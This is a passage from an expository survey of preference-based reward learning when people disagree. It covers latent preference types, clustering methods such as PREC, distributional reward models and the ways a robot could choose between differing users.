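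The first experiment compared models with one and two types, using 100 pairs of simulated people who ranked 15 randomly chosen groups of six clips. With two types, the error in the learned weights fell as more answers arrived. With one type, the typical error hardly changed, and the average error rose unsteadily because a single reward fitted neither person when their preferences were far apart. This is strong evidence that pooling fails when there are two types, but it doesn't show how often real people form two types, since the simulated people followed the two-type model exactly.

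The researchers then used 75 simulated pairs to compare ways of choosing questions. They tested information gain against choosing clips at random and against volume removal, the criterion that can favour comparing two identical trajectories. They measured how well each model predicted further rankings. In LunarLander, information gain needed about 35% less data than random questions to reach the same final result, and about 60% less than volume removal. On the Fetch recordings, it needed about 25% less than either alternative.

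Better questions also improved the behaviour the robot learned. In LunarLander, the researchers trained a separate policy for each of the 150 simulated people's rewards. Policies trained on rewards from information-gain questions scored significantly higher on the true rewards than policies trained on rewards from random questions.

### Studies with people

In the LunarLander study, 24 people ranked clips after being told to prefer either a soft landing on the pad (probability 0.6) or staying in the air as long as possible (probability 0.4). The instruction could change from one ranking to the next, and the program was not given it. The study tests whether a program can separate one person's changing goals, although the researchers supplied the goals and made them very different.

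The Fetch study was closer to a shared household. It involved 26 people in 13 pairs, and the researchers told them there was no correct shelf. For each question, the program chose one member of the pair at random, with the same 60–40 split, and learned from the ranking without knowing who gave it.

Each LunarLander participant and each Fetch pair answered 15 questions chosen by information gain, 15 random questions, and 10 more for testing the predictions. Learning was significantly faster with information gain in both studies. In LunarLander, the questions chosen by information gain matched the final accuracy of the random questions after 9 or 10 rankings, about 35% fewer. In the Fetch study, they needed about 10% fewer rankings to do so, and the two methods performed similarly by the end.

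These savings show that choosing good questions helps, but not that modeling people's preferences requires more than one reward. A smaller comparison tests this second claim using the random questions from both studies. The table shows each model's average log-probability for the test rankings, where higher is better. Random guessing would score −6.58, because six clips can be ranked in 720 orders.

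| Study | Single reward | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | −8.23 | −5.91 |
| Fetch robot | −5.21 | −4.70 |

In LunarLander, where the researchers had given people two goals, a model with two preference types did significantly better than a single reward. But it predicted the rankings only a little better than guessing, and the single reward did worse than guessing. The single reward was calculated by adding up the features of each ranking's favourite clip, ignoring the order of the other five, so a properly fitted one might have done better.

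In the Fetch robot study, where people used their own preferences, the difference was not statistically significant. Some pairs may have wanted the same shelf, or 15 rankings may have been too few to separate their preferences. The case for two types is therefore much stronger in the simulations than in the Fetch study, which most resembles a household.

### Costs and remaining ambiguity

The designer has to choose the number of types before fitting the model. Myers and colleagues tested what happens when that number is wrong, using a simulated population with five types. Models that assumed five or seven types predicted best, and only the model with one type did significantly worse. This suggests that assuming too many types is safer than assuming one. The test used rankings of six clips, but the theorem requires eight clips when there are five types, so good predictions don't show that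 the model found the correct five.

Myers and colleagues suggest fitting the model with different numbers of types and comparing the results. A better fit alone doesn't justify adding a type, because a model with enough types could fit every careless answer as a separate preference. Liang (2016) proposes in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* to minimise both the number of preferences and the number of choices they leave unexplained. The paper shows that this can recover the true number of preferences under some conditions.

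Ranking is also a lot of work. Each person in the LunarLander study ranked 40 groups of six clips, 240 in total. The effort does yield more information, since a ranking of six clips can carry up to 9.5 bits and a comparison carries at most one. An interface could also build each ranking from about ten comparisons, as long as it recorded that the same person made them all. But few people would want to rank this many clips every time they bought a robot.

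Separating the types leaves less data for each reward. With 15 rankings and a 60–40 split, about six come from the smaller type. The Fetch rewards have 13 weights, so many combinations of weights may fit those six rankings. For example, if the robot moved slowly whenever it used the top shelf, the rankings couldn't show whether a person liked the shelf or the speed. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that each reward in a mixture can have this ambiguity.

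Even with a perfect mixture, the robot has to infer which type the person in the kitchen belongs to. If the types are the two with opposite shelf preferences, a new user who ranks the top shelf first, the counter second and the bottom shelf last has a 99.8% probability of belonging to the first type. The robot can then use that type's reward, at least until the person's goal changes. If people of both types are waiting for the same banana, it still has to choose a compromise.

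## Third view, continued: grouping known users and learning a reward for each group

Many systems that collect answers could also record who gave each one. A program could then analyze each person's answers together, which makes preference types much easier to separate. It could also pool the answers of people with similar tastes, so that each reward is learned from more data than one person could supply.

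### What a user ID adds

Anonymous answers can't show whether a 70–30 split comes from firm disagreement, a slight lean that everyone shares, or 40% of people firmly preferring the majority option while the rest pick at random. Asking each person the same question twice can distinguish these cases. If people have forgotten their first answer by the second time, their two answers will match 100% of the time with firm disagreement, 58% with a shared lean and 70% with the mixture.

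In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use this information to train language models. They show that pairing each answer with just one other from the same person brings training closer to the average of people's rewards, but is not enough to recover that average exactly.

With more answers per person, a program can sort people into types. Comparing people's answers pair by pair is difficult because most answers will be missing. A set of 351 recordings, like the Fetch robot's, has 61,425 pairs. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) reduces each person's answers to one score per recording, its wins minus its losses. If someone picks the top shelf over both the bottom shelf and the counter, the top shelf scores +2 and the other two score −1 each. The program groups people with similar scores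 and fits a Bradley–Terry model to each group.

The counts work because, under the Bradley–Terry model, they preserve most of the difference between types while removing most of the noise. Wu and colleagues prove that if there are about as many users as clips, the number of answers needed from each user grows roughly with the square of the number of types, and only slowly with the number of clips. They also prove that placing a few people in the wrong group makes the group's learned reward only slightly less accurate. But the constants in the proof are so large that with 1,000 users, 1,000 clips and two types, the guarantee requires over 300,000 answers per person.

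### Groups in earlier robot studies

Before PREC, roboticists had already grouped real people, using demonstrations instead of comparisons. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, asked 18 people to show how a robot should drill screws that a person had placed. Expectation–maximisation (EM) found two types. "Safe" people wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in place, while "efficient" people wanted it to drill each one immediately. The program's grouping agreed with an expert's 96.5% of the time. The program then learned a reward for each type, and participants did the task with a real robot.

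In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) studied 18 people assembling an IKEA bookcase. People could make the 32 connections in an enormous number of orders, but most did similar steps together, and the program found three main groups. It then split people again by how they carried out each stage, such as attaching every shelf on one side first. Using both levels of grouping, it predicted which parts a new person would need next with 82% accuracy, compared with 69% when it grouped people by their exact sequences of actions.

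These studies suggest that people sometimes form a few groups. But both tasks involve a choice between distinct options, such as drilling now or later. People who differ in how much they value speed may instead be spread along a continuous range, with no obvious place to divide them.

### Too few groups, or too many

Grouping can still help when people don't form natural groups. Suppose 30 people differ only in the weight they give to speed, and their weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Estimating each person's weight from their own labels alone gives a typical error of 0.5. If the program instead divides people into equal-sized groups with similar weights and uses each group's average, the typical errors are as follows.

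| Number of groups | Error with few labels | Error with ten times as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 30 (one per person) | 0.50 | 0.16 |

With one group, most of the error comes from treating different people as the same, so extra labels barely help. With 30 groups, all of it comes from having too little data about each person. The best number of groups is in between, and it rises as people provide more labels. The example favors grouping because it assumes that the program is given the correct groups.

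#### The guarantee

Park and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off. Their program first uses everyone's answers to learn a set of features. It then looks for K sets of feature weights, and assigns each person to whichever set best explains their answers. Compared with giving each person their own best weights, the average loss of fit per answer is at most a constant times

√(d · K · log(n/d) / n) + average mismatch + a smaller term

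where d is the number of features and n is the number of answers per person. The first term measures noise, and going from two groups to eight doubles it. The mismatch measures how differently the same reward function can fit a person's answers and their group's answers. It tends to fall as groups get smaller and more alike.

Park and colleagues' second theorem extends the result from fitting answers to the quality of the robot's behaviour. Halving the noise part of the theorem's bound takes about sixteen times as many answers per person, compared with about four times as many in their guarantee for individual rewards built on shared features. They attribute the slower rate mainly to their method of proof.

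The second theorem makes several assumptions:

- Everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, and the program's model can represent those features.
- People's weights vary enough to reveal every feature.
- The data determine the features, apart from equivalent ways of writing them.
- There are enough pairs to estimate reliably how the features vary.
- The recordings adequately cover the behaviour of any policy the robot might learn.

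The last assumption is hard to meet for a robot with a few hundred clips. The theorem also assumes that the program finds the best grouping, while EM can settle on a worse one. The theorem doesn't require people to form distinct groups, because any differences within a group count as mismatch. But the noise term depends on the number of answers per person, not the number of people, so it doesn't reflect the main practical benefit of grouping, which is that similar people can share data.

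Tests on real people's judgements of text summaries give modest support for grouping. Park and colleagues divided five annotators, with 5,373 comparisons each, into two groups. With the larger of two language models, the grouped rewards predicted new answers significantly better than a pooled one. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) used 21 annotators. Its two group models chose the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the pooled model, all close to the 50% expected from guessing.

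### How PREC groups people while learning their rewards

Kim and colleagues developed PREC, short for Preference-based Reward Clustering, for robots that have many users but few labels from each. Users label short recordings as good or bad, and they don't all need to label the same ones. The method has six steps.

1. A neural network called an encoder learns to turn each state and action into 128 numbers, from which a second network can predict how the state will change. It learns from everyone's recordings but nobody's labels, so mistaken labels can't affect it. The encoder then stays fixed.
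2. The program sets up K reward models, one per group. Each turns the encoder's numbers into a reward.
3. The program calculates how well each group's reward explains each user's labels, and assigns the user to the best group.
4. It retrains each group's reward on everyone's labels, giving group members a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0.05. This is the "leaky" part of the method.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for eight rounds.
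6. It trains one policy per group with implicit Q-learning, a method that learns from existing recordings, so the robot doesn't have to practise.

#### One assignment step

The probability that user i belongs to group k is

P(group k) = ρₖ · Lᵢₖ / (ρ₁ · Lᵢ₁ + ρ₂ · Lᵢ₂ + …)

Here Lᵢₖ is the probability of all of user i's labels under group k's reward, and ρₖ, which stays fixed, is the expected share of users in that group.

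Suppose two groups have equal expected size, one with Ana's reward and the other with Ben's. A third person, Cleo, marks the top shelf "good" and both the bottom shelf and the counter "bad". The probability of a "good" mark is the logistic function of the reward.

| Cleo's label | Probability in Ana's group | Probability in Ben's group |
|---|---|---|
| Top shelf: good | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Bottom shelf: bad | 0.88 | 0.12 |
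| Counter: bad | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All three labels | 0.39 | 0.04 |

Cleo belongs to Ana's group with probability 0.90, so the program assigns her there. Her labels count at full weight towards that group's reward and at one twentieth of that weight towards the other group's.

Good/bad labels can also group people by how easily they are pleased. If Cleo had Ana's tastes but was easier to please, she might mark all three outcomes "good". She would then belong to Ben's group with probability 0.86, and her robot would put the bananas with the toys. Asking her to compare the two shelves would prevent this mistake. The mistake could not occur in Kim and colleagues' tests with error-free labels, because every scripted user had the same threshold for calling a clip good.

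#### What the leak does

Without the leak, a group that temporarily had only two or three members would learn its reward from very few labels. The reward could fit those members' quirks, and the wrong people could then be assigned to the group in the next round. The leak affects small groups most. If 30 people give equal numbers of labels, outsiders supply about 5% of the total weight in a group of 15, about 25% in a group of four, and 59% in a group of one. A lone dissenter's reward would therefore depend more on everyone else's labels than on their own.

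Kim and colleagues prove that repeating the two steps never worsens a particular measure of fit, provided that no retraining step worsens the rewards' weighted fit. The measure therefore converges, but the resulting grouping may not be the best one.

### Tests of PREC

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated locomotion tasks: a running cheetah, a four-legged robot, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. They used 30 scripted users, who gave different weights to three features, such as stable posture, regular gait and energy efficiency. A user marked a clip "good" if its weighted score was above 0.5.

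#### Finding the groups

In the first test, the program received 50 labels per user. The researchers scored the groupings by silhouette, which compares each user's distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group. They measured distance using the users' true weights. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means overlapping groups.

| Number of groups | PREC | Best alternative | Random groups |
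|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | −0.22 |

PREC had little advantage with two groups, and several alternatives did slightly better on the walker task. With five groups, its advantage was large, even though the best alternatives used the three true features, which PREC did not have. Those alternatives estimated each person's preferences separately before grouping people, and estimates from 50 labels were unreliable. PREC could use similar people's labels to improve the rewards while it was still forming the groups.

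#### Serving the users

In the second test, the researchers trained policies and measured how well they served each user according to that user's own weights. Users gave 50 labels each on the hopper and walker tasks and 100 each on the other two. The researchers calculated average welfare, the geometric mean, and the average among the worst-off 30%. They compared PREC with a single pooled reward, Xue and colleagues' steadier version of it, a separate reward for each person, and two models that take the user as an input.

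With error-free labels, PREC with three or five groups had the highest welfare by all three measures on all four tasks. This largely held when the researchers introduced errors into 16% or 28% of the labels. The two pooled methods had to fit conflicting preferences with one reward, while the individual and user-conditioned models had too few labels from each person.

On the walker task, the worst-off users' welfare was 0.48 with the full method, 0.36 without the leak, and 0.19 without either the leak or the pretrained encoder. So the leak helped the worst-off users here, even though it pulls small groups towards everyone else. The differences were much smaller on the cheetah task. At least one figure reported for the four-legged robot must be wrong, because one version has a geometric mean of 0.421 and an average of 0.413, and a geometric mean can't exceed the average of the same numbers.

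The results also depend on how many labels each user gives. On the hopper task, PREC generally did much better than pooled or individual rewards when users gave 10 to 50 labels each. With 500 labels each, individual rewards gave the highest average and geometric mean. The pooled reward was among the best for the worst-off users when labels were scarce, but fell far behind as labels became plentiful. This is roughly what one would expect from the trade-off, although even 50 labels is a lot to ask of a new user.

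Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work. The scripted users had fixed preferences, and PREC puts each person in one group for all their labels. PREC therefore doesn't address Myers and colleagues' concern that one person's goals can change.

### Fewer policies to validate

Even if individual rewards are better when labels are plentiful, a manufacturer might still prefer a few groups because someone has to check that each policy is safe. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered leg exoskeletons. In the United States, those for medical use are prescription devices, and regulations require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer might be able to repeat this work for three policies, but probably not for every wearer.

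This is a good argument for limiting the number of policies, at least where a mistake could injure someone. The argument is strongest if the manufacturer keeps the policies fixed after validation and only assigns new users to them. If new labels changed the groups' rewards, the manufacturer would have to retrain the policies and repeat the checks. It would also have to check what happens when a person is assigned to the wrong group, since a gait that suits one wearer might be unsafe for another.

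### Who chooses the number of groups

In PREC, whoever deploys the robot chooses the number of groups, K, partly according to how strict the regulations are. That is reasonable for a medical device, but the cost of validation is unrelated to how many kinds of preference people have. A manufacturer that can afford to validate only two policies will get two groups even if its customers form five.

Nikolaidis and colleagues let the data choose, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

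score = log-probability of the data − ½ · (number of parameters) · log(number of data points)

An extra group improves the score only if it explains the data much better. However, the researchers tried only two to ten groups, so the program could not have selected a single group for everyone.

BIC would not work well for PREC, because each reward network has about 33,000 parameters. With 1,500 labels, adding one network would add a penalty of about 120,000, while going from random guesses to perfect predictions would raise the log-likelihood by only about 1,000. BIC would therefore always choose a single group. It would be more practical to hold back some of each person's labels and choose the number of groups that predicts them best.

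### People between groups

Some people won't fit any group well. In Nemlekar and colleagues' study, at least four of the 18 people belonged to no group, and the program made more mistakes when predicting what they needed. PREC assigns everyone to a group, even if two groups explain their labels almost equally well. In the speed example with three groups, people with weights of 0.32 and 0.35 want nearly the same thing, but the first gets a robot trained for a weight of 0.17 and the second gets one trained for 0.5.

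Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, avoid choosing a number of groups in advance. Their program learns a reward for one person at a time, using that person's answers and those of anyone whose estimated preferences are similar enough. The designer sets a similarity threshold γ, and the bound on the error is proportional to

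√d · (1 + γ · √N₁) / √λ

where d is the number of features, N₁ is the number of borrowed answers from people who actually have different preferences, and λ measures how much the combined data reveal about the least-covered feature. A looser threshold brings in more data, which raises λ, but it also raises the bias from including the wrong people. In tests on synthetic data and text summaries, the gap from the best possible choices was 61% smaller than with a standard grouping method.

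The program can also ask the person a few extra questions about whatever the existing data cover worst. When the data are very uneven, one such answer can be worth as much as d ordinary ones. This would suit someone between groups, but giving each person their own reward means there are no longer only a few policies to validate. A simpler solution that keeps the number of policies small is to let people try each group's policy and pick the one they like, though this would be tedious if there were thirty policies rather than three.

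### When two groups share one robot

Ana and Ben may belong to different groups but live in the same house. PREC would have a good policy for each of them, but no rule for choosing between the policies when both want the banana put away. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a system that weighs arguments about the task and the users, then selects one preference for each action. This could help when circumstances favour one person, for example if someone is asleep and the robot should move quietly.

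The household could instead use the group rewards to choose a compromise. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, comparisons can determine this compromise only if the rule for choosing it is a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, such as their average. This rules out the worst-off rule and the geometric mean, which need a zero point for each group. PREC's good/bad labels provide one, but it depends on how hard the group's members are to please. If Ben's group rarely called anything good, the worst-off rule would tend to favor Ben.

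## Fourth view: the reward should record disagreement as uncertainty

Suppose everyone values a banana on the counter at 0, while half of them value one on the top shelf at 2 and the other half at −2. Both places average 0, so a single-number reward treats them alike. But a robot that doesn't know whose kitchen it is in should treat them differently, because the counter will leave anyone mildly dissatisfied, while the top shelf will please half of users and annoy the other half. People who take the fourth view want the reward model to give a range of values for each outcome, so that the robot can avoid the risk or ask first.

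### Two kinds of uncertainty

A robot may be unsure how good the top shelf is because it has few answers about that shelf. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, and more answers will remove it. The robot may also be unsure because people differ, and however many strangers answer, it still won't know what the next person wants. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, which more data of the same kind can't remove.

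Roboticists often measure uncertainty by how far an ensemble of several reward models disagrees, as Christiano and colleagues did with models trained on resampled answers. This method detects a lack of data but can miss a split between people. Suppose half the people prefer the top shelf and half prefer the bottom one, equally strongly, so that their answers split 50–50. The models' estimates of the reward gap between the shelves typically vary by about 0.2 with 100 answers, but only by about 0.02 with 10,000. With enough data, the models nearly all rate the shelves as equally good, even though every person prefers one of them.

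*RewardUQ* (2026) traces this to the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes one fixed reward and attributes all the randomness to people's answers. The only uncertainty about the reward is therefore epistemic. An ensemble could reveal the disagreement if each model learned from a different person, but that requires knowing who gave each answer.

This may be why choosing questions by uncertainty did not help with the crowd-sourced labels in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead separately estimates how much annotations vary and lowers the reward where they vary most. Its annotations were hand-crafted, so the variation did not come from people with different tastes.

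### Learning a spread for each outcome

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that pooled rewards follow the Borda count, also proposed distributional preference learning. It comes in two versions. The mean-and-variance version gives each outcome a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The predicted chance that someone prefers A to B is the chance that a value drawn from A's curve is higher than one drawn from B's:

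P(A ≻ B) = Φ( (m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both have a spread of 0.5, the prediction is 92%. If A's spread is 2 instead, the prediction falls to 69%. Training uses the same loss as the Bradley–Terry model, but with this prediction.

A bell curve centred on 0 implies that many people find the top shelf middling, when in fact nobody does. The categorical version avoids this by choosing a row of evenly spaced values and learning a probability for each:

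P(A ≻ B) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(A) · pⱼ(B) · wᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ(A) is the probability that A has the i-th value, and w is 1 if value i is higher than value j, ½ if they are equal and 0 if value i is lower. This version can put half the probability at each end, as real opinion sometimes does. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which uses a more flexible kind of distribution, reports that the learned distributions more often had several peaks when human ratings of a chatbot answer were split.

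#### Where the spread comes from

Each answer records only which of two outcomes a person prefers, so a program can learn the spread of values people give an outcome only by comparing it with several others whose values they agree on. Suppose everyone values a banana in the fruit bowl at 1 and a banana on the floor at −1, and nobody makes mistakes. The table shows how often people prefer the counter and the top shelf to each of these places.

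| Outcome | Against the floor | Against the counter | Against the bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 100% | – | 0% |
| Top shelf | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The top shelf does equally well against a bad outcome and a good one, which only a wide spread can explain. But if the recordings show only the two shelves and the counter, every pair splits 50–50. The means are then equal, and the formula predicts 50% whatever the spreads are. Anonymous comparisons could not reveal these opposite groups under the third view, and recording a range does not reveal them either.

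The spread reflects people's mistakes as well as their disagreements. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, including a person's own inconsistency. Mistakes about a clip filmed from a bad angle could therefore produce as much spread as disagreement about the top shelf.

To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, they use

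r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average squared spread)

where both quantities run over all the outcomes. A value of 1 means that one number per outcome is enough. In the banana example with both shelves, the counter, the bowl and the floor, the means have a variance of 0.4 and the average squared spread is 1.6. So r² is 0.2, and hidden context accounts for 80% of the variation in value.

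#### Experiments

In a small synthetic test, the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at the number itself. Above 0.8, half the people valued an option at twice the number and the other half valued it at zero. The method correctly learned wide spreads for the options above 0.8. It could compare them with the many options below 0.8, whose values everyone agreed on. A robot dataset may not have as many options that people agree on.

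The main experiments used language models. Human raters had compared pairs of chatbot answers, judging some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The researchers gave the program both sets mixed together, without labels showing which criterion applied to each pair.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
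| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixing, but they gave r² values of 0.89 and 0.63 on the same helpfulness data. A single r² value is therefore a poor measure of how much people disagree. It is more useful for comparing datasets when the same version is used on each.

The researchers then tested cautious choice, which scores each answer by a low quantile of its distribution instead of the mean. They used the 0.01 quantile, the value that only 1% of the distribution lies below. For a bell curve this is m − 2.33 · s, so a wide spread lowers the score. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. For the categorical version, switching from the mean to the low quantile reduced this rate from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. For the mean-and-variance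 version, the switch reduced the rate from 31% to 20% but lowered that accuracy by two percentage points.

This is good evidence that the method can find and use a conflict, but the conflict came from two sets of instructions, not from people with different tastes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) comes closer to that kind of disagreement because it used chatbot answers that several annotators had judged. Reward models with a single output gave similar rewards whether or not annotators agreed, while models that output a distribution could identify the answers that divided people. On one dataset, models trained on the annotators' full five-point judgments identified these answers better than mean-and-variance models did.

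### Fixing the scale of the spread

Even a varied set of comparisons does not determine the scale of the rewards. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same positive number does not change the model's predictions. This does not affect cautious choice, since the quantiles keep their order. But a rule such as "ask the user if the spread is above 1" has no fixed meaning, because the same answers fit a model with means and spreads ten times as large.

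Their remedy is to collect ratings of bad, normal or good as well. Say the boundaries between the ratings are at −1 and 1. If 84% of people rate the counter at least normal and 16% rate it good, the only bell curve that fits has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the figures for the top shelf are 69% and 31%, its mean is also 0 but its spread is 2. In general,

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = t₁ + s · z₁

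where t₁ and t₂ are the boundaries and z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the two shares, such as 1 for 84%.

The proof assumes that everyone uses the same boundaries. If some people are harder to please, their strictness will look like disagreement about the banana. Fang and colleagues did not have this problem in their experiments, which used language-model data, because they created the ratings automatically from the scores of another reward model or a language model. Their method predicted preferences better than the alternatives on four datasets in which people or AI judges had disagreed.

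### Keeping a set of whole reward functions

Recording a separate range for each outcome leaves out how the ranges are connected. Suppose a robot has two bananas to put away. Half the people value a banana on the top shelf at 2 and one on the bottom shelf at −2, and the other half have the opposite values. Each shelf then has the same range, from −2 to 2. If both bananas go on the top shelf, half the people get a total of 4 and the other half get −4. If one goes on each shelf, everyone gets 0. A program that adds up the ranges one banana at a time gets the same result for the divisive plan as for the even one.

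*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to distributional preference learning. The objection matters more for robots than for chatbots because a robot's reward usually adds up over many steps. The paper proposes keeping a set of complete reward functions or policies, each of which could describe one group of people.

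They use a procedure called lexicase selection to find candidates that are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other candidate agrees with all the same answers and at least one more.

1. The program creates a random set of candidates.
2. It shuffles the recorded answers and goes through them in order, discarding every candidate that disagrees with the current answer. If all the remaining candidates disagree, it skips that answer. It continues until one candidate is left or the answers run out.
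3. It repeats step 2 with new shuffles until it has a full new set.
4. It makes small random changes to the selected candidates and returns to step 2, until performance stops improving.

An answer that comes early in a shuffle has great influence, even if few people would have given it. Sometimes a minority's answers come first, and a candidate that suits the minority then survives.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that if nobody makes mistakes, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose Ana and Ben each compare all three pairs of banana placements once, without mistakes, and the candidates include all six possible rankings. One round of selection gives these results.

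| Ranking, best to worst | Whose ranking | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Top, counter, bottom | Ana's | 33% |
| Bottom, top, counter | Ben's | 33% |
| Top, bottom, counter | Nobody's | 25% |
| Counter, bottom, top | Nobody's | 8% |

The last ranking contradicts the only preference Ana and Ben share, for the top shelf over the counter. It stays in the set because it is the only ranking that puts the counter above the bottom shelf, as Ana does, and the bottom shelf above the top one, as Ben does. A mistaken answer could keep a useless candidate in the set in the same way. The set is therefore better read as a list of possibilities than as a survey of what people want, and the robot needs a few answers from its user to choose from it.

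In the experiments, the researchers used a few of each group's preferences to select a policy for it. In one test, an agent in a small grid could reach its goal through either of two doors, and two groups preferred different doors. The method found a good policy for each group, while repeated training with a standard method found a policy for only one of them. In simulated robot-arm tasks, one group wanted slow, safe movements and the other wanted speed. Over ten runs, the method tended to find better policies for each group than the standard method did, and a better compromise between the groups.

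Both tests used artificial groups, so they don't show how well the method works when real people make mistakes. The procedure also relies on random changes instead of gradients, which the researchers list as a limitation.

### Probabilistic rewards on robots

The robotic systems that come closest to this view record a different kind of uncertainty. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) taught a drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Five networks each predict the reward at every moment. The method uses the mean and standard deviation of their predictions to define a bell curve, then applies the same formula as the mean-and-variance version above.

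With 1,000 scripted comparisons in simulation, the drone scored 88.4% as high as one trained directly on a hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for the standard preference-based method. The learned policies also worked on a real 220-gram drone.

All the scripted answers came from one reward function, so the spread measures disagreement among the five networks, not among people. The designers partly set its size, because training penalises the networks if their average spread moves away from 0.05. The drone also earns a bonus for reaching situations in which the networks disagree, which encourages it to explore. This makes sense in a simulator when the networks disagree because they lack data. If the spread reflected disagreement between people, the same bonus would send the robot towards situations the household disagrees about.

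It is also unclear how much the bell curves helped. In the flight task, adding them raised the average score from 239 to 281. Adding the exploration bonus lowered it to 154, and regularly restarting the worst network then raised it to 382. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied widely.

In a further test, one person supplied the 1,000 answers in under five hours. Excluding ties, the answers agreed with the hand-written reward only 60.7% of the time, even though the same person had written that reward. This is a good reason to ask people instead of relying on a formula, but one annotator can't show how people differ. Merk and colleagues leave studies with several annotators to future work.

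#### Language models as judges

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *PrefCLM*, replaced human annotators with ten instances of the language model GPT-4. Each one wrote a program that scores a clip, and the programs used different criteria and weights. To combine them, the researchers used Dempster–Shafer theory, which divides each judge's belief among "A is better", "B is better" and "undecided". If a judge gives A a share a of its total score and B a share b, the beliefs are

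undecided = 0.3 · (1 − |a − b|)

A is better = a · (1 − undecided)

B is better = b · (1 − undecided)

Suppose one judge splits its score 80–20 in favour of A, and another splits it 40–60 in favour of B. The first judge's belief is 0.70 in A and 0.18 in B, and the second's is 0.30 in A and 0.46 in B. The remainder of each judge's belief is undecided. The program multiplies every belief of the first judge by every belief of the second. A product counts towards A if both judges support A, or if one does and the other is undecided, and likewise for B. Products in which one judge supports A and the other supports B count as conflict. They total 0.37 here, and the program discards them and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The result is 0.67 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.05 undecided, so the label is "A is better".

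The reward model receives only that label, so it has no record of the disagreement that the fusion used. With the setting of 0.3, "undecided" can never receive the most belief, even if every judge is almost evenly split, so the method always chooses A or B unless they tie exactly.

The method works well for getting one good label from several unreliable judges. It led to better learning than majority voting on the two simulated tasks that compared them, and came close to hand-written rewards on most of six simulated tasks. Ten people then tried a robot arm that fed them with a spoon, after the judges had revised their programs in response to each person's comments. The participants rated it significantly higher than a version that used a single language model. They had different wishes, but each had their own policy, so the method resolved conflicts only between language models.

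### Acting on a known disagreement

Even with a perfect record of how much people disagree, the robot still needs a rule for choosing where to put the banana. If it maximises the mean reward, the record makes no difference to its choice. If it maximises a low quantile, someone has to decide how low.

Suppose 95% of people value the top shelf at 2, 5% value it at −1, and everyone values the counter at 0. The 0.01 quantile for the top shelf is −1, so a cautious robot that uses this quantile leaves the banana on the counter to spare the 5% a mild annoyance. With the 0.1 quantile, it uses the top shelf. If the values instead followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the 0.01 quantile would be 0.33, and the robot would use the top shelf even under the stricter rule. Choosing a quantile is therefore a decision about how small a minority can block an outcome, much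 like choosing a welfare rule under the second view.

Caution often favours doing little. A cautious chatbot usually declines to answer, which was the right response to the harmful prompts in Siththaranjan and colleagues' tests. But a robot that hesitates to bring someone their medicine may do more harm than one that brings it in the wrong cup. Inaction is also safe only if people agree about it. Ben likes the counter least of the three placements, so leaving a job half-finished is also risky in a household like his. The reward model won't capture that risk if the dataset contains few comparisons with unfinished jobs.

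If the user is nearby, asking is usually better than guessing cautiously. The robot can learn more from the reply if it keeps a set of whole reward functions instead of a separate range for each outcome. An answer that the top shelf is good doesn't narrow the ranges for the bottom shelf or the counter, but it can rule out every reward function inconsistent with it. If the only candidates are the two with opposite shelf preferences, and the user picks the top shelf over the bottom one, the robot can also infer that the counter is better than the bottom shelf.

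## Fifth view: one reward model should take the user as an input

A robot that asks Ana which shelf she prefers needs a way to act on her answer. People who take the fifth view would train one reward model on everyone's comparisons and give it both what the robot did and a description of the user as inputs.

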